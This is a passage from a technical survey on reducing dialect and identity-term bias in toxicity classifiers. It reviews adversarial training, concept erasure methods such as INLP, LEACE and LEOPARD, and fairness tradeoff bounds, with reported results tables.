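New coded terms cause classifiers to miss abuse rather than raise false alarms. *IYKYK* (2025) describes earlier research with a glossary of 300 antisemitic dog whistles, expressions whose hateful meaning only insiders recognize. A penalty that applies only to listed words does no harm in these cases, because a new code word is not on the list, so the classifier can learn it from labelled examples. Methods without a fixed list are riskier. Attention entropy discourages reliance on any single word, even when a code word is the only sign of hate in the sentence, and D-BIAS would mask a code word that often appears beside the name of the group it targets.

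A list of neutral identity terms does not cover reclaimed slurs, and in Kennedy and colleagues' experiment some slurs for gay people became more important to the classifier once it relied less on neutral words. Adding slurs to the list would help keep the classifier from flagging people who use them among themselves, but it would also remove the clearest sign of many attacks. Invariant rationalization lowered the false positive rate for tweets with slurs from 81% to 71%, but the reported rates are consistent with a test set containing only 14 harmless tweets with slurs, which would make the improvement one or two tweets.

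The five commercial moderation services in *Lost in Moderation* all missed implicit hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, while flagging too many reclaimed slurs and too much speech that argues against hate. Large language models can use context to make these distinctions, but they do not always do so unless instructed. *Explain the Flag* (2026) combined a vocabulary of harmful terms with a language model and found that, with the first prompt, the model tended to flag every occurrence of a listed term. Results seemed to improve once the prompt told the model to work out the term's meaning first.

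Even members of the targeted groups often disagree about reclaimed slurs. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators to judge posts containing a slur that their own community has reclaimed. The study covered three slurs, with 100 posts for each. Agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some annotators would report a post if an outsider had written it but not if a member of the group had. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the judgments annotators made when they assumed the writer was an outsider. The text often does not reveal whether the writer belongs to the group, and in those cases a classifier that sees only the text cannot tell, whichever words it relies on.

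## Adversarial training against a network that predicts the group

In adversarial training, developers supply a group label for each training text, and the adversary learns which features of the text reveal the group. Nobody has to list the many small differences in vocabulary, spelling and grammar that make up a dialect.

### Encoder, classifier and adversary

The encoder H turns a text x into a representation H(x). From this representation, the classifier C predicts the toxicity label y and the adversary D predicts the group z, for example whether a tweet is in AAE. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce the classifier's error and increase the adversary's. If the representation contains no information about the group, the classifier's output cannot depend on the group, because the representation is its only input.

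Gradient reversal trains all three parts in the same step. Training relies on the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, place an extra layer between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The adversary's weights therefore move to reduce its loss, and the encoder's weights move to increase it. In effect, the encoder minimizes

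L(C(H(x)), y) − λ L(D(H(x)), z)

where L is the cross-entropy and λ sets the strength of the reversal.

The other standard scheme trains the adversary and the rest of the model in turns. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used it against dialect bias, in three steps:

1. Train the encoder and classifier on toxicity alone. The representation then contains everything useful for that task, including signs of dialect.
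2. Hold the encoder fixed and train the adversary for two epochs (passes through the data) to minimize L(D(H(x)), z).
3. Hold the adversary fixed and train the encoder and classifier for two epochs to minimize α L(C(H(x)), y) + (1 − α) L(D(H(x)), 0.5).

They repeated steps 2 and 3 ten times. The 0.5 in step 3 trains the encoder to make the adversary give AAE a probability of 50% for every tweet. The adversary term is 0.69 at that point and rises to 1.20 if the probability is 90% or 10%. Gradient reversal instead rewards the encoder for making the adversary wrong, but if the adversary is wrong 90% of the time, flipping its predictions identifies the group correctly 90% of the time.

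The weight α balances detecting abuse against hiding dialect from the adversary. Xia and colleagues chose 0.05, which gives the adversary term 19 times the weight of the classification term. Larger values easily led to overfitting and a sharp drop in accuracy on validation data. With values near zero, accuracy was poor even on the training data.

### Results for African American English

Xia and colleagues trained one classifier on the Founta tweets and another on the Davidson tweets, with dialect labels from the Blodgett detector. Besides the usual test sets, they tested on 20,000 AAE tweets from the Blodgett corpus, which they assumed were all harmless. To check this assumption, they searched for 20 words from a hate speech lexicon. These words appeared in about 2% of the AAE tweets and about 20% of the tweets in the hate speech datasets.

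| Training data | Measure | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Accuracy | 81.18% | 80.27% |
| | F1, averaged over classes | 66.15 | 66.80 |
| | FPR for "abusive", AAE test tweets | 20.94% | 17.69% |
| | FPR for "hateful", AAE test tweets | 3.23% | 2.60% |
| | FPR for "abusive", Blodgett tweets | 16.44% | 14.29% |
| | FPR for "hateful", Blodgett tweets | 5.03% | 4.52% |
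| Davidson | Accuracy | 91.90% | 90.68% |
| | F1, averaged over classes | 75.15 | 76.05 |
| | FPR for "offensive", AAE test tweets | 38.27% | 42.59% |
| | FPR for "hateful", AAE test tweets | 0.70% | 2.06% |
| | FPR for "offensive", Blodgett tweets | 23.68% | 24.34% |
| | FPR for "hateful", Blodgett tweets | 0.28% | 0.83% |

On the Founta data, the adversary removed about a sixth of the false alarms for "abusive" and lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. One tweet that the new classifier no longer flagged began "I am hungry and I am dirty as hell bruh". The table has no false positive rates for white-aligned tweets, so it does not show whether the gap between the dialects narrowed or the classifier just flagged fewer tweets in both. F1 rose slightly, so the classifier probably did not miss many more abusive tweets than before.

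On the Davidson data, every false positive rate rose. Xia and colleagues point out that annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in this test set as toxic, compared with 71% in the Founta test set. That left only 49 harmless AAE tweets on which the classifier could improve. The false positive rate for "offensive" also counts hateful tweets that the classifier calls offensive. The two reported rates are consistent with a total of 162 tweets, in which case the rise would be seven tweets.

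But the rates also rose on the 20,000 Blodgett tweets, which a small test set does not explain. A more likely reason is that the Davidson data has too few harmless examples of AAE, and hiding the dialect does not supply them.

Even on the Founta data, versions of the model with lower false positive rates often had lower accuracy. The adversary's accuracy at detecting AAE fell by 2 to 10 percentage points during training. The toxicity classifier's accuracy also dropped sharply after six epochs on the Davidson data and eight on the Founta data.

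### Why the adversary's input determines the kind of fairness

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, give the adversary the classifier's output instead of the representation. They show that giving the adversary one more input changes which fairness criterion the training is meant to satisfy.

In the earlier example of 1,000 comments, 20% mention the identity. With no other information, an adversary does best by predicting a 20% probability for every comment, which gives an average loss of 0.500. If the toxicity classifier is perfect, 43% of the comments it flags mention the identity, compared with 16% of the rest. An adversary that receives the flag can use this difference to cut its loss to 0.478. Training therefore pushes the classifier to make errors until flagged and unflagged comments mention the identity equally often, which is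 demographic parity.

If the adversary also receives the true label, its loss is 0.478 before it receives the flag, because 43% of toxic comments and 16% of harmless ones mention the identity. A perfect classifier's flag adds no information to the label, so adversarial training doesn't change that classifier. The original classifier in the example has an FPR of 20% for identity comments and 5% for the background. Among harmless comments, 44% of those it flags mention the identity, compared with 14% of those it doesn't flag. Its flag therefore lowers the adversary's loss to 0.461. The adversary stops influencing the classifier's training only when the flag gives no information about the group beyond what the label gives, a condition called equalized odds. Training the adversary on harmless comments alone would equalize only the FPR.

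The general argument uses conditional entropy, the lowest average loss possible with given information. An adversary that receives only the output Ŷ can reach a loss of H(Z | Ŷ), which equals H(Z) only if the output is independent of the group Z. An adversary that also receives the true label Y can reach H(Z | Ŷ, Y), which equals H(Z | Y) only if the output is independent of the group among texts with the same label. This assumes that the adversary predicts as well as possible and that training converges. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell acknowledge that convergence is hard to guarantee and that their proof about it relies on conditions most neural networks do not meet. On census data about income, they equalized the error rates of men and women to within about 1%.

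Xia and colleagues don't give their adversary the toxicity label, so their training pushes the classifier towards demographic parity, which means flagging both dialects equally often, even though they judge the result by the false positive rate. When annotators have labelled AAE tweets toxic more often than other tweets, a classifier that agrees with them can't achieve this parity, so hiding the dialect conflicts with predicting the labels.

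Removing that conflict from the training data seems to make a difference. Iftimie and Zinn (2020) tried both gradient reversal and alternating updates on the Founta tweets in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, which they posted online in 2025. They first used equal numbers of AAE and white-aligned tweets but kept different proportions of labels in each dialect. Standard training gave an accuracy of 80.1%, and a second classifier could identify the dialect from the representation 83% of the time. Adversarial training lowered the second classifier's accuracy to below 35% in most cases and slightly raised accuracy on hate speech, but the gap in false positive rates between the dialects hardly changed.

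The adversary's 35% accuracy at predicting dialect does not prove that the information is gone, because reversing every prediction would give 65% accuracy. But an adversary that always predicts African American English (AAE) could also score this low, since white-aligned tweets are far more common in the Founta data.

Iftimie and Zinn then discarded more white-aligned tweets so that both dialects had the same proportions of each label. This alone lowered accuracy to 77.7% without reducing the disparity. Adversarial training on the new data made the two dialects' error rates more similar, but partly by raising false positives for white-aligned tweets. For people whose tweets were harmless, this was levelling down. The training also caught more of the abuse in white-aligned tweets. When Iftimie and Zinn merged the four labels into two, toxic and not toxic, the gain in similarity disappeared.

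### What a fresh classifier can still recover

The main objection to adversarial training is that group information can remain in the representations even when the adversary fails to predict the group. Elazar and Goldberg tested this on 166,000 training tweets from the Blodgett corpus, half of them in AAE. The main task was to predict either whether a tweet had contained a happy or a sad emoji, or whether it mentioned another user. After adversarial training, they fixed the encoder and trained an attacker, a new network with the same architecture as the adversary, to predict the dialect from the representations.

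On the emoji task, the adversary's final accuracy was 49.0%, no better than guessing, but the attacker reached 56.0% on the same tweets. On 166,000 tweets not used in training, an attacker reached 59.7%. In the table, "skewed" means that most tweets with one emotion came from one dialect.

| Task | Task accuracy, standard | Task accuracy, adversarial | Attacker's accuracy, standard | Attacker's accuracy, adversarial |
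|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Emoji, skewed | 79.5% | 76.8% | 73.5% | 60.6% |

The attacker may outperform the adversary because the adversary trains against an encoder that keeps changing. The encoder only has to defeat the current adversary, whereas the attacker can train on a fixed representation for as long as necessary. Overfitting was not the cause, because attackers could also recover the dialect from the tweets used in adversarial training. Elazar and Goldberg found that the tweets whose dialect attackers consistently identified contained rarer words. These words appear too rarely in training for the adversary to remove their association with a dialect.

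Xia and colleagues tested whether their representation had lost dialect information with the same adversary they used in training, which weakens their evidence that it had. A new classifier trained to predict dialect from the representation might have recovered more. Later researchers responded by strengthening the adversary, or by calculating which parts of the representation to erase instead of training an adversary to find them.

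### Several adversaries

Training against several adversaries might help because each could detect a different trace of the group. Elazar and Goldberg found that five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy on the emoji task from 56.0% to 54.8%, while task accuracy fell from 64.7% to 63.8%. Two adversaries worked less well than one, leaving the attacker's accuracy at 57.4%, and with ten the model could not learn the task. Larger adversaries and higher values of λ helped only in some settings. In Xia and colleagues' hate speech experiments, using several adversaries made dialect harder to predict than using one, but did not consistently lower the false positive rate.

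Adversaries that differ only in their random starting weights tend to learn the same thing. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, add a penalty for this:

λ_diff Σ ‖hᵢᵀ hⱼ‖², over all pairs of different adversaries i and j

Here hᵢ is the matrix of hidden vectors that adversary i computes for a batch of texts. The penalty is zero when the matrices are orthogonal, so it pushes the adversaries to detect different signs of the group.

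They tested this on the emoji task, with an encoder already trained on more than a billion tweets. In the training data, 80% of the happy tweets were in AAE and 80% of the sad ones were in standard English, but the test data were balanced. For each emotion, the table gives the gap between the dialects in the share of tweets classified correctly.

| Method | Accuracy | TPR gap | TNR gap | Dialect recovered from representation | Dialect recovered from output |
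|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 71.6% | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 | 31.8 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

Adding more adversaries helped only when they were diverse, and diversity also made results vary less between runs. Accuracy rose because the test data lacked the training data's link between dialect and emotion, so a classifier that relied on that link made more mistakes. The same change could lower measured accuracy on a hate speech test set that shares the training data's biases.

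An attacker could still recover the dialect from the representation about 84% of the time, yet the predictions became much fairer. This is possible because the output layer can ignore information that the representation contains. A model whose representation reveals the group is not blind to it, but its error rates may still have become more equal, so developers need to measure both how well an attacker can recover the group and how much error rates differ between groups.

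### Hiding the identity but not the fact that someone is a target

For identity term bias, hiding every trace of a target may remove evidence that a comment is hateful. Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, therefore separate three levels of detail: whether a comment mentions any identity (occurrence), which of five categories it belongs to, such as religion, and which of 24 specific identities it is, such as Muslim. Each level has its own small classifier, and the update for the encoder's weights θ combines all their gradients:

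θ ← θ − η(∇J_tox − λ₁∇J_occurrence − λ₂∇J_category − λ₃∇J_identity)

J is each classifier's loss, and η is the learning rate. The encoder unlearns a level when its λ is positive and learns it when λ is negative. For example, with λ₁ = −1 and λ₂ = λ₃ = 0.25, BERT is trained to encode whether a comment mentions a group, but not which one.

The researchers trained the models on 100,000 comments from Civil Comments. To test the models on unfamiliar groups, they then removed all comments mentioning a religion from the training data and tested separately on comments that do and don't mention one. The table gives the F1 score for toxic comments.

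| Method | Trained and tested on all comments | Trained without religion, tested on other comments | Trained without religion, tested on religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Identity words and proxies masked | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Unlearn occurrence | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Unlearn identity | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Learn occurrence and category, unlearn identity | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
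| Learn occurrence, unlearn category and identity | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Unlearning the specific identity improved F1 on religious comments by 0.01 to 0.02 and lowered it by 0.01 to 0.03 on the others. Unlearning occurrence was clearly worse, which supports keeping that information. But the simplest version, which only unlearns the identity, did best on religious comments, so the hierarchy had no visible benefit there. Schäfer and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences this small could be chance.

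There may also have been little identity information to remove, since after standard training the small classifier could predict the specific identity with an F1 of only 0.07. The adversary lowered this to 0.05. The scores do not show whether false alarms became rarer, although some examples suggest they did. The standard model flagged a comment that began "Every Texan and Republican should be blessed with a gay son or daughter", but the adversarially trained model did not.

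In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) combine an adversary with training on the words that annotators marked as reasons for a label. On HateXplain, their RoBERTa model was 8.9 percentage points more accurate than plain BERT, and its F1 was 6.8 points higher. These gains can't all be attributed to the adversary, because the model also has a stronger encoder and extra training information. When they strengthened only the adversary, F1 fell modestly, but the words that influenced the model's predictions matched the annotators' choices about equally well for every targeted group.

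### Filters for groups absent from training

Adversarial training can only hide groups that have labels in the training data. GetFair, Chen and colleagues' method, tries to extend the correction to new groups. It inserts a filter for each group between BERT and the classifier. Each filter is a small network that changes BERT's representation. Another network, called a hypernetwork, generates the filter's weights from a standard word vector for the group's name, so it can produce a filter for "Muslim" even if no training post mentioned Muslims. If a post mentions several groups, GetFair averages the weights of their filters.

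The adversary tries to identify the group from the filtered representation, in alternation with the rest of the model, which minimizes

L_hate + μL_reg + γL_imi − λL_dis

L_hate is the classification loss and L_dis is the adversary's loss. L_reg keeps the filters of two groups about as similar as the groups' word vectors, and L_imi keeps predictions close to those made without the filter.

Chen and colleagues tested GetFair on groups absent from training, using Civil Comments and Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of posts from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They compared it with five other debiasing methods, including one that uses an adversary to train a fairness trigger. The last two columns show the average gap between a group's error rate and the overall rate, in percentage points.

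| Dataset | New groups | GetFair accuracy | Best accuracy of the other methods | FPR difference | FNR difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Muslim, white | 73.7% | 68.9% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Civil Comments | Female, Black | 77.8% | 71.0% | 0.1 | 5.7 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Religion, sexuality | 71.1% | 70.5% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Age, disability | 70.7% | 70.6% | 0.2 | 1.2 |

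The comparison doesn't include a classifier without debiasing, so it doesn't measure how much GetFair reduces accuracy. The fairness figures are also easier to achieve than they look. Each test set contains only posts about the two new groups, so the overall FPR is roughly an average of the two groups' FPRs. If the classifier wrongly flagged 40% of harmless posts about each group, the FPR difference would be zero.

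Chen and colleagues summarize fairness by the harmonic mean of the two differences, which stays close to the smaller one. For comments about women and Black people, the mean is only 0.2 points, despite an FNR difference of 5.7. Removing L_reg raised the mean for the Muslim and white groups from 0.4 to 4.3 points, while F1 fell only from 0.726 to 0.718. GetFair also needs a list of the groups a post mentions to choose a filter. The experiments took this list from human labels, but a platform would need a detector.

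### Adversaries without group labels

*MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) does not use group labels. Its method, multilayer adversarial bias removal, adds a bias detector to every layer of the encoder. Each detector uses only its layer's output to predict whether the main model will classify the text correctly. If the detector predicts success with high confidence without access to the correct label, MABR marks the text as biased, on the assumption that the main model is using a shortcut. It also marks every text that the main model misclassifies. An adversary at each layer then learns to distinguish marked texts from the rest, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to remove the difference.

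The tests used the emoji task, with dialect as the group, and a task of predicting people's occupations from short biographies, with gender as the group. The TPR gap in the table combines the gaps for all labels.

| Task | Encoder | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, MABR | TPR gap, standard | TPR gap, MABR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | BERT | 77.1% | 76.6% | 24.3 | 13.7 |
| Emoji | RoBERTa | 77.9% | 76.3% | 26.1 | 12.6 |
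| Occupation | BERT | 86.9% | 85.7% | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Occupation | RoBERTa | 86.3% | 85.2% | 13.2 | 10.9 |

On the emoji task with BERT, Just Train Twice left a 19.1-point gap at 76.2% accuracy. Using several layers mattered more for RoBERTa than for BERT. Without them, the gap was 16.2 points for RoBERTa and 14.5 points for BERT.

MABR's central assumption is that simple features that make a text easy to classify are shortcuts. This is doubtful for toxicity, because explicit insults are among those features. MABR might therefore weaken some of the best evidence of abuse along with the misleading associations. Yin and colleagues did not test it on toxicity.

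### Removable debiasing modules

The methods so far change the model permanently. Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022), in *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, store the changes separately, so that a developer can switch them on or off. For each protected attribute, such as dialect, their method learns a module of differences δ, most of which are zero, and adds them to the trained model's weights θ to debias it. Training minimizes three losses together: one for the main task, one for hiding the attribute by gradient reversal, and one for the number of nonzero differences. Every module feeds the same output layer, which keeps the representations compatible and lets developers add several modules at once.

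A developer can train the modules alongside the main model or add them to a finished one. Each has at most 1% as many weights as BERT, and some gender modules have only 0.01%. The hate speech experiment used about 62,000 Founta tweets with dialect labels from the Blodgett detector. Across this and two other tasks, Hauzenberger and colleagues report that the modules hid the attribute at least as well as retraining the whole model did and maintained task performance.

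A removable module lets a platform return to the original model if the debiased one misses too much abuse, without keeping a full copy of each version. The platform can also hide a protected attribute for some inputs and keep it for others where it matters. However, modules for different attributes may interfere with each other, and Hauzenberger and colleagues tested a combination only for gender and age, on the task of predicting whether a tweet mentions another user.

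## Erasing group information from representations

Concept erasure transforms the representations from an already trained encoder so that classifiers can no longer predict an attribute such as dialect from them. The developer then trains the toxicity classifier on the transformed representations. In adversarial training, by contrast, the adversary is trained to detect group information while the encoder is still changing, and a classifier trained later can often recover information the adversary missed.

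Linear erasure is guaranteed to work only against linear classifiers, which multiply each number in the representation by a fixed weight and add up the results. After linear erasure, no linear classifier predicts the group better than one that ignores the text and gives every tweet the same probability. A toxicity classifier with hidden layers can still use the traces of group information that remain. Nonlinear erasure is meant to work against every classifier, including neural networks, so it must make the representation statistically independent of the group.

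### A projection by hand

Suppose the encoder represents each tweet by two numbers. Two tweets in AAE are at (6, 4) and (4, 6), and two white-aligned tweets are at (6, 0) and (0, 6). The coordinates sum to 10 for the AAE tweets and 6 for the others, so the sum reveals the dialect. The group means are (5, 5) and (3, 3), so on average the groups differ along the direction (1, 1). A projection removes that direction by subtracting half the sum from each coordinate.

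| Tweet | Before | Half the sum | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | (6, 4) | 5 | (1, −1) |
| AAE | (4, 6) | 5 | (−1, 1) |
| White-aligned | (6, 0) | 3 | (3, −3) |
| White-aligned | (0, 6) | 3 | (−3, 3) |

Both means are now (0, 0). The average of a linear score over a group equals the score of the group's mean, so every linear score now has the same average in both dialects.

The dialect can still be recovered, though. The first coordinate is 1 or −1 for AAE tweets and 3 or −3 for white-aligned ones, so a classifier that uses only its absolute value can be right every time. Even a linear rule, "white-aligned if the first coordinate exceeds 2", is right for three of the four tweets. The guarantee still holds because it covers convex losses such as cross-entropy, not the number of correct answers. A linear classifier trained with cross-entropy does best by giving every tweet a probability of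 50%. But a toxicity classifier that flagged tweets whose first coordinate exceeds 2 would flag half of the white-aligned tweets and none of the AAE ones, despite equal average scores.

### Iterative nullspace projection and LEACE

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in 2020, repeats such projections:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the group.
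2. Project the representations onto the classifier's nullspace, the directions that have no effect on its output.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and continue until none does better than chance.

In the example, one round is enough because the classifier's weights point along (1, 1). The weights that best separate two groups usually do not point along the line between the group means. A projection then leaves some difference in means that the next classifier can use, and each round deletes more of the representation.

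Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that linear erasure succeeds exactly when every group has the same mean representation. By Jensen's inequality, a linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if each text's representation were replaced by its group's mean. If the means are equal, this replacement gives the classifier the same input every time, so it cannot beat a constant prediction. If the means differ, a small weight along the difference lowers the cross-entropy below that of a constant prediction.

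Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), equalizes the means with one formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all representations. The matrix W whitens the data, removing correlations and giving every direction the same variance. P keeps only the directions that vary with the group, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. LEACE subtracts the result from the original representation. It changes the representations the least, in average squared distance, of all affine transformations (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that equalize the group means. In the example, it moves the AAE tweets to (5, 3) and (3, 5) and the white-aligned tweets to (7, 1) and (1, 7), so both means are (4, 4).

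With two groups, LEACE removes a single direction. Belrose and colleagues also compared it with INLP on each word's part of speech, which had 18 possible values. LEACE removed 17 of BERT's 768 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

### Matching whole distributions

LEOPARD, which Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) present in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, also uses a projection but tries to make the groups' whole distributions match, not just their means. It measures the difference between two groups by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

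MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

Here a and a′ are different texts from one group, and b and b′ are different texts from the other. The function k measures similarity, from 1 for identical representations to nearly 0 for distant ones. If the groups have the same distribution, a text is on average as similar to texts from the other group as to other texts from its own, so the MMD is zero.

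LEOPARD writes the projection as P = UUᵀ, where U has r columns, and trains U to minimize

MMD² + γ‖UᵀU − I‖²

The second term keeps P close to an orthogonal projection, which preserves distances within the r dimensions it retains. A smaller r erases more group information but also more of the other information. Because the MMD term does not explicitly equalize the means, a second version applies LEACE first.

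Projection cannot remove some differences between groups. In the two-dimensional example, projecting the four tweets onto a line never makes the two dialects match, so LEOPARD would have to delete both dimensions.

Saillenfest and Lemberger tested LEOPARD on DIAL, a benchmark of 176,000 tweets from the Blodgett corpus, balanced for dialect and sentiment. Its main task is predicting whether a tweet is happy or sad, not detecting hate speech. They also reran FaRM, from *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022), and its successor KRaM. Both methods train a neural network that spreads out the representations within each group until the groups are hard to tell apart. The table includes a neural network's accuracy at recovering the dialect, where chance is 50%. The last two columns are in percentage points.

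| Method | Dialect recovered | Sentiment accuracy | TPR gap between dialects | Gap in share predicted happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 88.0% | 75.8% | 15.0 | 12.9 |
| LEACE | 84.5% | 75.7% | not reported | 8.5 |
| FaRM | 53.7% | 73.9% | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 73.9% | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD, r = 75 | 73.3% | 73.5% | 10.1 | 6.1 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD, r = 15 | 57.2% | 70.2% | 5.1 | 3.5 |
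| LEOPARD alone, r = 15 | 56.8% | 67.4% | 4.2 | 1.1 |

LEACE barely reduced accuracy, but a neural network could still recover the dialect almost as easily as before. LEOPARD hid most of the dialect information only when it discarded 285 of the 300 dimensions, which lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points. FaRM and KRaM hid the dialect better and lowered accuracy by only 2 points. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute LEOPARD's weakness here to its linear projection.

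### Reconstructing the text with the group supplied

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, published in October 2026, use an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an input and reconstructs it. The encoder e turns a representation x into a code z = e(x). The decoder d receives both the code and the group c and tries to restore x. Training minimizes

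‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ · HSIC(z, c)

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures statistical dependence of any form, and with a suitable kernel it is zero only if the code z is independent of the group. The decoder receives the group as a separate input, so the encoder need not store it in z but must store everything else the reconstruction needs. The toxicity classifier would then use only z.

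The theory treats a representation as a combination of the group C and all other content U. If the code Z is independent of C, the information it shares with the representation X is

I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C)

The last term is the uncertainty about X that remains when the code and the group are known. Perfect reconstruction reduces it to zero, so no other code independent of the group can retain more information about X. Real training achieves neither perfect reconstruction nor exact independence, and Simai and colleagues do not claim that it does.

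They also assume that U is independent of C, which is unrealistic for hate speech because U includes toxicity, which is more common in comments about some groups than about others. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues made one part of U increasingly dependent on the group. As the dependence grew, the code still hid the group but lost more of that part of U.

Their experiments used DIAL's sentiment task and a second task, predicting whether a tweet mentions another user. Neither is hate speech detection. The table gives the range over three types of classifier.

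| Task | Dialect recovered | Always guessing the commoner dialect | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 62.4–64.1% | 63.1% | 62.1–67.2% |
| Mentions | 52.9–57.3% | 50.1% | 69.1–70.7% |

When the gap between the dialects' predicted sentiments was about 3 points, the method was roughly 69% accurate. Obliviator, an earlier nonlinear method, reached about 60%, or 67% when it also used the sentiment labels. These figures are not comparable with LEOPARD's, because the representations come from BERT and the sentiment data are unbalanced.

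Some dialect information remained. A statistical test found no dependence in any of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets, but with 5,000 tweets per sample, it found dependence in 13 of 20 samples for mentions and 10 of 20 for sentiment.

### Does erasure make decisions fair?

The argument for erasure has four premises:

1. The classifier treats groups unequally because it uses group information in the representation.
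2. Erasure removes that information.
3. Without it, the classifier flags every group equally often.
4. A classifier that flags every group equally often is fair.

The first premise may be false, because unequal errors can also come from scarce training data or wrong labels. Predictions can also become fairer while the representation still reveals the group, as they did with Han and colleagues' diverse adversaries. On DIAL, LEACE reduced the gap in predicted sentiment by a third, but a neural network could still recover the dialect 84.5% of the time. *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) found no correlation between how easily a protected attribute can be recovered and how fair the predictions are, according to the summary by Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language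 Models*. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) similarly reports that, across 19 language models, measures of bias inside a model do not necessarily correlate with fairness in its applications.

Erasure hides group information only from certain classifiers and only on certain data. LEACE equalizes the groups' mean representations on the texts used to fit it, but the groups' means may still differ on new texts. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that nobody can guarantee a representation is fair without access to the data it will be used on.

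The third premise holds if the representation is fully independent of the group, since the classifier has no other input. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) extends this to imperfect erasure by showing that the harder it is to predict the group from the representation, the closer any decision based on it must come to demographic parity. Linear erasure equalizes average scores between groups but not the share of texts that score above a threshold, as in the example of the four tweets.

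Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, so that a linear classifier could no longer predict it. They then predicted each person's profession from the representations. Erasure reduced the gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the profession classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158, even though this classifier was also linear.

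He, Li and colleagues (2026) give a likely explanation in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. In the example of 1,000 comments, 30% of identity comments and 10% of background comments are toxic. Suppose a linear score averages 1 point higher for toxic comments than for harmless ones in both sets. If harmless comments averaged the same in both, the identity set's overall average would be 0.2 points higher. LEACE makes the overall averages equal. If the 1-point difference survives, harmless and toxic identity comments must then each score 0.2 points lower on average than their background counterparts, so the classifier is more likely to miss attacks on the group.

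He et al. prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear scores. If the attribute and the label are associated, no representation that keeps a linear signal for the label can have equal group means both overall and within each label. Their variant of LEACE equalizes the means separately for each label, which is a linear counterpart of equalized odds. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the performance lost with LEACE, but they did not test it on text.

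### The Zhao and Gordon bound

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculate how much error demographic parity makes unavoidable. Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of toxic comments in two groups, and q₀ and q₁ the shares that the classifier flags. If 30% of a group's comments are toxic and the classifier flags 10%, it must miss at least 20% of the group's comments. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between the two shares:

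Err₀ ≥ |p₀ − q₀| and Err₁ ≥ |p₁ − q₁|

Under demographic parity, q₀ and q₁ have the same value q. The triangle inequality then gives

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − q| + |q − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

In the example, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. This holds for any encoder and any classifier.

The sum can be exactly 0.20, but developers can distribute the errors differently. The table assumes perfect knowledge of which comments are toxic.

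| Share flagged in both sets | Error rate, identity set | Error rate, background | Overall accuracy | Attacks on the group missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 96% | 40 of 60 |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 20 of 60 |
| 30% | 0% | 20% | 84% | 0 of 60 |

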